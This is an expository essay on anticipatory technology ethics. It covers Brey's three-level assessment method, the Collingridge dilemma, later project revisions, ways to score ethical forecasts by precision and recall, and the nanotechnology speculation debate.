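# Assessing the ethics of AI agent abilities before they exist

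## How the three-level method works

Anticipatory ethics is the study of the moral issues that technologies not yet in wide use may raise. Its practitioners hope to influence what engineers build and what governments permit while those decisions can still change. Until the early 2000s, most ethicists of technology wrote about machines and practices already in use, and they worked in separate specialities such as bioethics, computer ethics and environmental ethics. In 2005 the philosopher Jim Moor argued that this approach was poorly suited to the revolutions he expected in genetics, nanotechnology and neurotechnology, and he asked ethicists to start earlier. Several groups then proposed methods for doing so. The best known is anticipatory technology ethics (ATE), which Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, introduced in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging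 Technologies* (2012). Brey asks the assessor to examine a technology at three levels: the techniques themselves, the products made from them, and the ways people use those products.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Any method of this kind faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still redirect it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are clear, he wrote in his book, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). A technology's effects on society are hard to predict early because they depend on which products companies make, who buys them and how people rearrange their lives around them, none of which has happened yet. Later, the factories, habits and political interests that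 have grown up around the technology make it hard to change.

Genus and Stirling find that many authors cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, which includes advice that does not depend on predicting the future. As they describe it, he advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer options with low fixed costs, and to favour technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Many small power stations fit this advice better than a few giant ones. Brey instead assumes that ethicists can learn enough about a technology early on to identify some of its problems in advance.

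The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, draws on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation to argue that regulators coped well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits known pollutants, and chemists can work out their effects. Regulators had more trouble when the harm depended on how people responded to an invention, or when a single name covered a loose and changing collection of techniques. The article's examples of such names include artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. If the article is right, assessors will do better to study something narrower than "AI" as a whole.

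AI agents and their capabilities are narrower objects. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or buying things, with little step-by-step human direction. A capability is a kind of task that a system can complete at a stated rate of success under stated conditions. One example is repairing a fault in unfamiliar software, unaided, half the time; being good at programming is too vague to count. As of December 2026, agents work alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They still fall short of human professionals on much open-ended paid work. Agents in general have therefore left the early stage for which Brey designed his method, but it can still be applied to the capabilities they lack and to the products and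 habits that may form around those capabilities.

### Generic issues and forecasts

Brey distinguishes two ways of doing ethics under uncertainty. In the generic approach, the ethicist considers only what will be true of a technology however it develops. For example, engineers developing nuclear energy already knew that any design would produce radioactive waste. Similarly, genetic technology would involve changing genetic material, whatever it was used to make. A generic issue is a moral issue likely to arise in nearly all products and uses of a technology. The approach involves little speculation and identifies only a few issues.

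In the forecasting approach, the ethicist starts from particular future devices and uses. For example, if nanotechnology is expected to give doctors and patients particles that deliver drugs to a chosen part of the body, the ethicist can ask about privacy, confidentiality and informed consent in their use. These issues do not follow from the general idea of manipulating matter at a tiny scale. Forecasting therefore identifies more ethical issues, but each depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

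Brey considers forecasting the better approach to the extent that forecasts are reliable, but in 2012 he offered no measure of their reliability. In *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017), he conceded that forecasts of emerging technologies had often been completely wrong and that nobody had thoroughly tested the current methods. He expected these methods to work better over one to five years than over thirty. When several firms are developing household robots that store personal information, he wrote, one can predict with some confidence that such robots will reach the market and create new privacy risks. Probably nobody can reliably know whether conscious robots of superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years. The distinction seems sensible, but it rests on judgement and gives an assessor no figure for how far to trust a three-year forecast.

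Brey developed his method partly in response to problems he saw in earlier ones. In 2006 Palm and Hansson had proposed "ethical technology assessment", in which ethicists work closely with developers and go through a checklist of nine issues. Brey found it vague about what the ethicist should ask and how to analyse the answers. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding had proposed scenarios in which morality changes along with technology. Privacy, for instance, might matter less in a society where personal information is everywhere. Brey objected that these scenarios predict which controversies the public will have, whereas an ethicist should identify the issues that deserve attention. Some serious issues never attract notice because the technology is too opaque, and some public controversies rest on a misunderstanding. His objection is reasonable, but his own method judges future technology by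 values that are widely accepted today, and the scenarios were meant to allow for the possibility that those values may change.

### The three levels

At the technology level, the assessor examines techniques independently of what anyone later builds from them. Brey defines a technology as a collection of techniques that share a purpose, a domain, or a formal or functional feature. Under this definition, nuclear technology is the collection of techniques for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei.

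The artifact level covers the kinds of things that engineers make with the techniques. For nuclear technology, these include reactors, bombs and ionization smoke detectors. Brey also includes procedures, such as food irradiation.

At the application level, the assessor considers a particular configuration of an artifact or procedure, or its use by particular people for a particular purpose. Brey's nuclear examples mostly stop before this level, but they can be extended. One type of reactor has two different applications if it supplies a city with electricity in one place and a government uses it to produce material for weapons in another.

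An issue can arise at the technology and artifact levels for any of three reasons. The examples in the table come from Brey and his companion paper of the same year, *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*.

| Why the issue arises | Technology level | Artifact level |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent character: the thing is controversial in itself | Genetic engineering manipulates DNA, which some people regard as a violation of the natural order | A video game contains depictions that degrade human beings |
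| Unavoidable consequences: nearly every product or use brings them | Nuclear energy leaves radioactive waste | Petrol cars emit greenhouse gases |
| Risky applications: some possible products or uses are bad enough to put the whole in question | Nuclear technology makes a bomb possible | Smartphones allow companies to track where their users are |

These reasons require very different amounts of knowledge about the future. An objection to altering DNA requires no forecast. A claim about unavoidable consequences requires evidence about nearly every form the technology could take. An argument from a risky application requires only one possible product, which makes it easy to construct and hard to refute. Such arguments cover both the atomic bomb, which governments went on to build, and "grey goo", the fear that microscopic self-copying robots will multiply beyond control, which Brey gives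 as an example of the same kind of issue. His categories do not separate the two, so the forecast and the evaluation that follows it must do so.

At the application level, Brey groups the issues differently. Some concern the intended use. For example, in vitro fertilisation is no longer very controversial, but using it to impregnate older women is. Others concern side effects on users, as when a drug causes cancer in people who take it for a long time, or computer games deepen the isolation of players who already have few friends. Still others concern people who do not use the artifact, such as the neighbours of a factory that emits toxic fumes. The issues become more specific as the assessor fixes more details of the setting, such as who the users are, how long they use the artifact and in what country.

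Brey warns against assuming that the issues at the technology level are the deep ones. He writes that any problems with nuclear fission itself probably matter less than the specific problems of nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

The levels are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Brey wonders whether an industrial robot is a type of service robot, which would make it an artifact, or a service robot used in industry, which would make it an application. He thinks the answer may depend on whether engineers design it differently. The problem is worse for AI agents, because a company can turn one general-purpose agent into a bookkeeper or a salesman by giving it different written instructions. Brey counts configuration as part of application, so much of what matters morally about such an agent will appear only at the application level, where forecasts are hardest to make.

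### Where the forecasts come from

Brey recommends different sources of knowledge for different levels. At the technology level he would ask engineers, who know which techniques the field contains and which they may develop next. He thinks the ethicist will usually not need to consult anyone else at this level.

Consulting engineers is not enough to forecast artifacts and applications, so he recommends a sequence of steps. The ethicist first reads existing forecasts and studies in technology assessment, the field that examines the effects of new technologies on industry, the environment and society. Next, the ethicist uses surveys and roundtables of experts, including historians and sociologists of technology and people who know marketing, because which products appear depends partly on what people will buy. Company plans, policy documents and science fiction may also supply ideas, as long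 as someone checks that they are feasible. If these sources don't provide enough information, the ethicist does a new futures study, preferably with specialists.

The companion paper describes three ways forecasters can identify future products. They can start from the technology and ask what it might become when combined with others; from a domain, such as the home or the hospital, and ask what would be useful there; or from a human need and ask what might satisfy it. Ideally, this produces a list of likely artifacts and applications across many domains, with expected dates. Brey admits that no such list will be complete and that some items will never appear, because forecasters misjudge what is feasible, affordable or acceptable to people.

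General forecasts also leave out much that ethicists want to know. A market study of portable medical tests, for example, may include an estimate of how many clinics will buy them but not identify which patients will go without. Brey therefore expects ethicists to extend the forecasts themselves wherever harm, rights, well-being or unfair distribution is at stake. This could bias the forecasts toward harm, since people who look only for trouble tend to find it. Engineers' forecasts, by contrast, tend to be too optimistic. In his 2017 chapter, Brey cites the philosopher Federica Lucivero's warning that scientists and engineers tend to promote hopeful visions that help them sell their ideas, and he notes that she has developed a method for judging how plausible scientists' projections are.

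### From forecast to moral judgement

After making a forecast, the assessor begins the identification stage. Brey has the assessor restate a value as observable conditions, a step he calls operationalisation, and then compare those conditions with the forecast. For example, he describes information privacy as the right to control access to personal information about oneself, so people have it when they can in fact control that access. The assessor asks whether the predicted system is likely to give them this control or whether there is a significant probability that it will not.

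The assessment depends heavily on the restatement. Someone who thinks of privacy as freedom from observation could object to a system that watches people constantly, even if it gives them perfect control over the recordings. The same system might be acceptable under Brey's definition.

To decide which values to test, the assessor works through a checklist with four groups:

- **Harms and risks:** bodily harm, pain, psychological harm, damage to human capabilities, and harm to the environment or to society.
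- **Rights:** freedom, autonomy, dignity, privacy, property and other human rights, together with animal rights and welfare.
- **Distributive justice:** fair distribution of goods and risks, equal treatment, social inclusion, and justice between rich and poor regions and between generations.
- **Well-being and the common good:** happiness, knowledge, friendship and the like, and support for democracy, culture and vital institutions.

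Brey recognizes that a checklist makes people overlook whatever is not on it. For example, an assessor working through an ordinary list of human values would not come across the proposal that advanced robots should have rights. So he also has the assessor read the existing literature on the technology and examine each artifact from the bottom up, drawing on the values of the people it affects or on the assessor's own moral intuitions.

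In the next stage, evaluation, the assessor asks how important each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and where values conflict. Brey gives no scale, weights or rule for combining importance with likelihood, so two careful assessors could rank the same issues differently. He calls parts of the approach "still sketchy", and this seems to be one of them.

The remaining stages are optional. In design feedback, engineers use the findings to change the product. In responsibility assignment, the assessor says which duties fall to designers, sellers, users and public bodies. A governance stage produces recommendations for policymakers. Brey took the governance stage and the division between identification and evaluation from ETICA, an EU project on emerging information technologies.

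Brey illustrates how the levels work together using ambient intelligence, then the name for surroundings full of hidden sensors and computers that respond to the people in them. At the technology level, he borrows the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich's analysis of four features of such systems that bear on privacy. The systems are everywhere, are invisible, sense their surroundings, and amplify memory. Invisibility by itself raises a generic issue, because people who don't notice a device won't know that it is collecting information about them.

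The assessor takes the artifacts from forecasts. Brey mentions refrigerators that take stock and buy food on their own, and music systems that choose what to play from the apparent mood of the people present. The ability to recognise emotions threatens privacy, whoever owns the device. New issues appear at the application level. For example, a device might ask its user to consent to its decisions, which works for most adults but not for young children or adults who are not mentally competent. The assessor then weighs the loss of privacy against gains in security or well-being. To protect privacy, designers might store less data, encrypt it and ask for consent, and legislators might address the remaining problems through regulation.

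The example makes the method look workable. It also shows how much the method depends on its forecasts, since an ethicist who had never thought of a refrigerator that buys things could not have asked who is responsible for the purchases.

### Revisions

Brey and others have since changed the method. SIENNA, an EU project on human genomics, human enhancement and human-machine interaction, turned it into a seven-step procedure. *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies* (Brey, King and colleagues, 2021) describes this procedure, along with methods for foresight, impact assessment and consultation. SIENNA's researchers, who also applied the method to AI, use the word "product" at the middle level instead of "artifact", which suits software and procedures less well. *From speculation to reality* (Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the usage with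 an autonomous military drone. As a product, the drone raises questions of accountability and bias in any setting. Its use in war also raises the questions of whether an attack is proportionate and whether the drone can tell soldiers from civilians.

Hopster (2022), in *The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies*, adds a fourth level, for society as a whole. His examples are smartphones, which changed how people communicate and look things up, and deepfakes, which undermine trust in what people see online. The addition fills a gap, because an assessor who examines one use at a time can see that a fake video wrongs the person it depicts, but could easily miss the general loss of trust that all such videos cause together.

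Hopster acknowledges that foresight becomes exceedingly difficult at this level, because societies take up technologies in such complex ways. He thinks it works better here to treat the introduction of a technology as a social experiment that ethicists accompany and regulate. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has worked out thirteen conditions for such experiments. Among other things, the organisers must contain hazards as far as is reasonably possible, inform the people involved, and obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body. This approach is close to Collingridge's own preference for small, reversible steps.

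The most thorough revision came from TechEthos, an EU project that examined climate engineering, digital extended reality and neurotechnology between 2021 and 2023. Umbrello and colleagues, who took part in the project, report four gaps in Brey's method: it does not make foresight an integral part of the work, it relies on experts and neglects the wider public, it does not explain how the choice of forecast period affects the findings, and it has the assessor look for harms but not benefits.

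The complaints about the public and about benefits are fair. Brey allows the people affected to contribute their values but does not require it. At the identification stage, he has the assessor look only for negative effects, even though the last group on his checklist names good things a technology might support. The complaint about foresight fits his papers less well, since everything the ethicist analyses at two of his three levels comes from forecasts. It applies better to SIENNA, where some exercises in imagining the future were optional. For the forecast period, the proposed remedy is to study the stories people tell about technology and accept that some moral considerations will stay opaque, which may be wise but does not provide any dates.

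TechEthos also replaced the three levels with five: technology family, technology, technique, application and use case. For example, climate engineering is a family, carbon capture and storage is a technology within it, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from air is a technique, which someone may then use at a particular industrial site. The researchers needed the finer divisions to compare three very different fields in one scheme. For an assessor studying a single technology, five levels may mainly add more boundaries to argue about. No version has become standard. Bhalla and colleagues (2025) list ATE as one of several existing frameworks and see a need for a coherent one that combines their best elements.

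### Likely futures and plausible futures

The most far-reaching TechEthos revision is to look for plausible futures instead of the likely ones that Brey's assessor looks for. Umbrello and colleagues write several contrasting scenarios without asking which is most probable. The social, technical, economic, environmental and political parts of each scenario must be consistent with one another.

There are good reasons to compare contrasting scenarios rather than predict the most likely future. The comparison helps people question claims that a future is likely by asking who makes them, on what evidence and with what motive. A company that presents its product as inevitable, for example, has an interest in being believed. People without technical training can discuss scenarios, whereas they could contribute little to an estimate of probability. Assessors who look beyond the most likely future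 are also less likely to neglect an improbable disaster.

However, "plausible" has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. In 2017, Brey himself used "plausible futures" to mean futures with a non-negligible likelihood of happening. A scenario can be internally coherent without meeting even that low threshold. Adding detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. Suppose a scenario needs five developments, each with a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have occurred. The chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, although the fifth may help the reader make sense of the other four.

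Without estimates of likelihood, the assessor also loses a way to set priorities. In Brey's evaluation stage, the assessor estimates how likely an issue is to become significant. Umbrello and colleagues instead propose six steps that start with describing the technology, then cover its philosophical dilemmas and the values and stories attached to it, and end with interviews with the people involved and a set of questions for designers. None of these steps includes estimating a probability. A regulator with money to prepare for three problems out of thirty would learn which problems people care about and why, but not which are likely to occur.

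If writers claim only that their scenario is coherent, then when its events don't occur, they can say they never predicted them. This protects the assessment from refutation but exposes it to the charge of speculation, which critics had already made against the ethics of nanotechnology.

An assessor can combine the two approaches by involving the public in writing plausible scenarios to find issues, then giving each issue a rough probability and a forecast period at the evaluation stage. The probabilities will often be poor, but a regulator can use an estimate such as "one chance in ten by 2030" to decide how much preparation an issue deserves. With enough of these estimates, later readers can also check how good the assessor's judgement was.

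## How to tell whether an assessment was right

Later readers can check an assessor's judgement only if they agree on what counts as being right. They need a list of the problems the assessor named in advance, a list of the significant problems that later arose, and a way of matching the two. A named problem that occurred is a hit, and a significant problem that occurred without being named is a miss. A named problem that did not occur is an averted problem if people prevented it by acting on the warning, and a false alarm otherwise.

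### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of named issues that became real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the assessor had named. Computer scientists judge search engines by the same two measures, where precision is the share of results that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant pages that the engine finds.

In a hypothetical report on robots that look after elderly people at home, the assessor names 20 issues. Ten years later, nine of them have become significant problems, and so have six issues the assessor didn't name. The assessment therefore has nine hits, 11 false alarms and six misses.

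Precision = 9 ÷ (9 + 11) = 45 per cent

Recall = 9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 60 per cent

The assessor can usually improve either precision or recall by letting the other fall. Naming 200 issues would probably catch more of the 15 problems but add many false alarms. Naming only the issue most likely to be right would give a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 7 per cent. Whether 45 per cent is good enough depends on what people do with the list. A manufacturer can accept many false alarms if the precautions cost little, while a government considering a ban needs to be surer.

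An assessor can also raise both precision and recall by making the issues vaguer, without predicting any better. Suppose the report had replaced its 20 issues with five labels: privacy, safety, fairness, employment and loneliness. Over ten years, at least one real problem would probably occur under each label, which would raise precision to 100 per cent. If 14 of the 15 problems fit under the five labels, recall would rise to 93 per cent. But the label "privacy" doesn't tell a manufacturer what to change. The longer list might have warned that the robots would send video of people bathing to the company's servers, and an engineer could then have kept the video on the robot.

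Real forecasts have the same weakness. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied how people had expected the telephone to change American life. According to Elon University's summary, people predicted that it would further democracy, help grassroots organisers, let people move out of cities and change how armies fight. People made nearly the same predictions about the internet, invented a century after the telephone, so these forecasts are of little help in understanding either invention.

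Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, found similar vagueness in the warnings that developers publish with their AI models. For example, the developers of one text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". Swindlers have used fake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada, and someone used one to invent a congressman's endorsement of a Taiwanese party, but a reader could not have worked out either danger from that description. Rao and colleagues want every description of a risk to include at least the situation in which the harm might occur.

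An assessment can also be too detailed. An assessor who predicted the make of robot and the month of the scandal would almost never be right. A warning is probably detailed enough if someone who believed it would have known what to do differently.

### Timing, weight and influence

In the nineteenth century, many people expected the telephone to bring news and concerts to large audiences. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) describes a telephone newspaper that an entrepreneur started in Hungary in 1893. It eventually gained more than six thousand subscribers, but radio later made such services obsolete. Someone scoring the forecast in Hungary while the service was popular would have called it correct, while someone scoring it fifty years later might have called it a failure. Stating the period a forecast covers tells scorers which date to use. The publication date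 also matters, because naming a problem that newspapers have already reported doesn't show foresight.

Counting also treats all problems as equally important. Suppose 14 of the 15 robot problems harm a thousand people each, and the assessor missed the other one, which harms a million. Recall is still 60 per cent by number of problems, but below 1 per cent by people harmed. The scorer should therefore compare how much weight the assessor gave each issue with how serious it turned out to be.

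An assessor's influence on decisions should be judged separately from their accuracy. Good evidence of influence would be a law that cites the report, or engineers who can point to a design they changed after reading it. Influence can also do harm, for example if a false alarm leads a company to cancel a robot that would have helped elderly people.

Even then, people may disagree about what happened. Pool warned that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". Marianne Boenink describes an example in *Debating the Desirability of New Biomedical Technologies* (2011). In the 1970s and 1980s, Dutch experts assessed breast cancer screening before the government introduced it nationally. They studied the health gains, the cost and the organisation required, and left the ethical questions to public debate. In 1991, members of parliament questioned the proposed age limits and warned of overdiagnosis,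 in which doctors find and treat tumours that would never have caused harm.

Both issues later became public disputes. Associations for the elderly complained of age discrimination, and in 1998 the upper age limit rose from 69 to 75 after new evidence suggested that screening older women could be effective. Arguably, the politicians had foreseen the dispute over age limits and the experts had missed it. Overdiagnosis is harder to score because the scorer would have to decide which doctors to believe. A critical review in 2001 concluded that screening might do harm, but a committee of the Dutch Health Council found it effective enough to continue.

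### Problems that never happened

If people acted on every warning in an assessment and every precaution worked, none of the predicted problems would occur, and the assessment's precision (the share of predicted problems that occurred) would be zero. A scorer who ignored averted problems would therefore give the lowest mark to the most useful assessment.

In the robot example, suppose the manufacturers say that they prevented four of the 11 problems that did not occur. Counting those four as successes raises precision from 45 to 65 per cent, and recall from 60 to 68 per cent. However, both the manufacturers and the assessor have an interest in making this claim, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. Publishing the scores both ways is safest. The assessor should remove an issue from the list of false alarms only if there is evidence that the problem was developing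 and that someone stopped it because of the warning.

The philosopher Seth Lazar claims a success of this kind in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that defends anticipatory ethics in general. He says biased machine-learning systems have so far done less harm than a reader of the research might have feared. He gives the researchers much of the credit because they showed that careless use would produce predictable biases, proposed remedies and argued against deploying systems that nobody could repair. He offers no figures for the expected or actual harm.

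One of his examples, face recognition, belongs to a field with better data. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from photographs. MIT News reported error rates of 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions whose error rates for this group were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

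There is good evidence that the improvement came from the audits and not from a trend across the whole industry. The follow-up test also covered Amazon, which the first audit had left out, and Buolamwini told reporters that "Amazon was where their competitors were a year ago", according to Valley News. A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), measured the difference in error rates between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The difference was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which had both been publicly audited by then, and 19.10 for Clarifai, which had not.

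This case is weaker evidence for Lazar's claim. The companies were already selling these programs, so the auditors corrected an existing problem. Lazar allows for this when he says that researchers intervened "ex ante (or at least early)". The audit in *Saving Face* also found large disparities on other tasks, which may mean that companies fix only what auditors test in public. And errors on test photographs don't show how many people were wronged.

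The harm may also look modest because the researchers overestimated it or because much of it went unrecorded. Lazar's explanation would gain support from company records showing that the research led banks or employers to repair or drop biased systems before using them. It would also gain support if firms that ignored the research had higher rates of wrongful refusals than similar firms that followed it. Equally low rates at both would undermine the explanation, as would evidence that companies held systems back because of their cost.

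Existing records don't show whether Lazar's claim is right. Rao and colleagues classified 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found that discrimination and toxic content was the largest category, at 27 per cent. The problem clearly persists, but we can't tell from this figure how many cases there would have been without the research. Lazar's claim is plausible for the audited face programs, but it hasn't been proven for machine learning as a whole.

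### Warnings that begin with "if"

Lazar advises ethicists to ask what hazards would follow if AI systems gained a certain capability, without predicting that they will gain it. For example, he argues that capable agents would tend to concentrate power further in an economy dominated by large technology platforms. If such agents never arrive, that does not prove him wrong, because he only claimed what would follow if they did. Even if a capability arrives and the predicted harm does not occur, the warning may have been sound, because people and institutions often come through real risks unharmed.

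The assessor may still have made mistakes. X may have been too unlikely, on the evidence at the time, to justify much spending on preparation. If X had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and Y had a 30 per cent chance of causing harm once X arrived, the chance of harm by this route was 3 per cent. A regulator who prepared as if it were 30 per cent would have neglected something else. The assessor may also have defined X too vaguely for anyone to tell whether it has arrived. Agents already act "autonomously" by some definitions, but may never do so by others.

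The reasoning from X to Y can also be criticized, whether or not X happens. The assessor may have overlooked a law that already protects Y, or relied on an effect that had proved weak in earlier systems. Scorers should count conditional warnings separately from predictions and record how many of their conditions were met. If 18 out of 20 never were, the assessor may have worried about the wrong things without making any false statement.

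### How often anyone has checked

Systematic evaluations of ethical foresight are scarce. Some practitioners would say that scoring assessments misunderstands their purpose. The International Association for Impact Assessment describes technology assessment as an early warning system that never aimed to predict exact effects and their timing. That is a good reason to excuse a predicted date that is wrong by two years, but a warning system still has to be reliable, because people soon ignore one that keeps raising false alarms.

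Pool's book is still one of the most substantial reviews of past social forecasts. He and his students searched official documents, speeches, trade publications and marketing literature from around the turn of the twentieth century (Pew Research Center, *The Future of the Internet I*). They found 186 predictions, covering 65 years (Book and Frontani 2002, *Forecasting the Internet*). Pool sorted the predictions by whether they were about how people would use the telephone, how it would change society, or both. He found that the best forecasters considered the technology and its market together, which supports Brey's advice to consult people who know marketing.

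Book and Frontani repeated the exercise with 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995. They declined to grade them because the wording of most made them "impossible to measure". The exceptions were predictions that gave numbers. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, while the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf expected 300 million by the end of the decade, which proved much closer. Book and Frontani also mention a study in which high-school seniors predicted the success of technologies as accurately as industry experts and academics did. An assessor's score should therefore be compared with what people could have achieved without any special method.

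Technical forecasts are easier to grade. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of them good and timely, although about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications were correct. These figures are a kind of precision score, so they don't measure how many important inventions Kahn and Wiener left out, and they concern engineering rather than ethics.

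For AI, the study by Rao and colleagues comes closest to a systematic check. They compared the incident database with 37,401 mentions of risk by developers and 967 risks collected from research. Malicious use accounted for 22 per cent of the incidents, 17 per cent of the risks from research and only 4 per cent of the developers' mentions. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18 per cent of the risks from research but 4 per cent of the incidents.

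These figures are shares of attention and do not measure precision or recall. Developers who devote 4 per cent of their warnings to misuse have still warned of it. The comparison also does not check whether each warning came before the incidents. The database depends on news reports, which are more likely to cover a fraud than a slow rise in inequality. Design tools such as the one described in *RiskLens* (2026) now search records of past incidents for harms that a new product might repeat. They may well prevent some repetitions, but scoring their output against the same records would test only how well they retrieve known harms.

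The methods have had even less testing. *Ethical Foresight Analysis* (Floridi and Strait, 2020) reviews six families of them, including Brey's, and compares their costs, their sources and the people they consult. It reports no success rate for any of them, and it notes that Palm and Hansson's ethical technology assessment lacks a clear threshold for a successful forecast. The review also found no recorded use of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to forecast the ethical outcomes of a technology. It says that successful methods tend to forecast small, local moral changes more reliably than changes in institutions or principles. That seems likely, since small changes involve fewer unknowns, but the paper gives no data for it.

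Floridi and Strait suggest testing new products with simulated malicious users, but they don't propose testing the forecasting methods against past cases. *What is anticipatory ethics about?*, a short post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, criticizes Brey and later reviewers for not evaluating how well any forecasting method performs. Its author believes that the methods do no better than chance. The criticism is largely fair, but the author has no data on the methods' performance either.

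## Nanotechnology and the charge of speculation

The best-known argument that anticipatory ethics is mere speculation came from a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann accused ethicists of debating improbable futures as if they were going to happen, and of neglecting what laboratories and companies were already doing. We can now compare many of those futures with what happened.

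### The visions and the money

In the 2000s the word "nanotechnology" covered two very different activities. Hundreds of companies and universities were making materials from tiny particles, for products such as cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and antibacterial food containers. A much smaller group studied molecular manufacturing, Eric Drexler's idea from the 1980s that machines could build objects by placing atoms one at a time. Adam Keiper's *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007) describes hopes for a factory the size of a microwave oven that would turn raw materials into laptop computers, and for smaller machines that would repair the cells of ageing bodies. Since nobody could assemble such small machines by hand, Drexler proposed that they make copies of themselves. They would need carbon to do this, and *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* points out that they could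 take it from sugar, wood or human beings.

The imagined machines raised more dramatic questions than the face creams did. Ethicists asked whether molecular manufacturing would end scarcity, whether brain implants would let others read a person's thoughts, and who would have a right to a longer life or a better memory.

Governments paid for much of this work. In December 2003 the United States adopted the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which provided for research on ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns. The law, now part of the U.S. Code (2018), mentions two concerns by name: the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The main recipients of the money for societal research were two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and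 the University of California, Santa Barbara. By 2007 the government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology. Although legislators had asked scholars to study such remote consequences, they were paying engineers for better materials, and according to The New Atlantis none of the government's research money had gone to Drexler's machines.

The European Commission funded similar work, including DEEPEN (2006–2009), a project on ethics and public participation. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) recall in *From Nano to Quantum* that promoters of nanotechnology had seen the public reject genetically modified food and wanted to "get it right the first time". In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that nanomaterials would face a moratorium unless ethics caught up with the science. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) counted a dedicated journal, at least ten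 books and more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology. They concluded that a new gap had opened because most of the ethicists had run ahead of the science.

### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised both supporters and opponents of human enhancement for a pattern of reasoning in which "an imagined future overwhelms the present". The writer begins with a possibility, for example that engineers might connect brains directly to machines. The writer then presents a problem that demands attention now, such as that this research threatens our privacy because machines will read our minds. Readers start worrying about privacy before anyone has shown that the connection is likely, or even feasible.

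Nordmann accepts that a conditional statement can be sound. He agrees that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He rejects the shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that research will soon conquer ageing is an accomplice to murder. That version drops the condition and gives the reader a duty to support the research.

A forecast based on a trend can hide a condition in the same way, since it holds only if the trend continues. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, roughly four years later. At "a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020. The phrase is ambiguous. If the devices gained the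 same number of bits every year, they would reach about 170 bits a minute by 2020, or roughly four words. If they became 20 times faster every four years, they would overtake ordinary conversation, at about 150 words a minute, around 2013. The 2020 forecast matches neither calculation, and the minutes give no reason to expect either trend to last.

Nordmann contrasts this with the response to global warming. Politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it, without asking ethicists to prepare for life in a world under water.

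Ethicists can answer that the fault lies in careless writing, since a careful author keeps the "if" in view. Nordmann concedes that Moor and another philosopher, John Weckert, raised the possibility of tapping people's brains "in a highly qualified hypothetical manner". Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, thinks speculation has a place in early reflection on a technology, provided that the writer makes clear how well founded each claim about the future is. But he denies that the result can ever count as applied ethics, which deals with practical decisions. He calls it explorative philosophy, which examines what people's visions of the future mean, what they imply about human beings and how much anyone knows about them. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more the inquiry should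 remain theoretical.

Nordmann would accept much of this. He doesn't object to far-fetched cases in philosophy, such as Descartes' evil demon, because philosophers can learn from them without believing them. He and Grunwald both allow speculation but object to presenting it as practical advice. But under this restriction, a legislator deciding whether to fund a line of research would get no recommendation from explorative philosophy, and by the time applied ethics could supply one, the technology might be hard to change.

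### Scarce attention

Nordmann's next premise is that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which nobody should waste on implausible futures. He argued that ethicists discussed mind-reading machines while overlooking deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat tremors and severe depression and can change a patient's mood. He also thought that new materials deserved more attention, because few inventions of the twentieth century had mattered more than plastics. Nordmann and Rip added the example of remote patient monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

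The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the amount of speculation is a distraction. In her view, ethicists should work wherever they can protect or create the most value, whether the issue is current, likely or remote. She argued that a sufficiently terrible outcome can deserve preparation even if very improbable, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies. She warned that a ban on excessive speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important projects in ethics.

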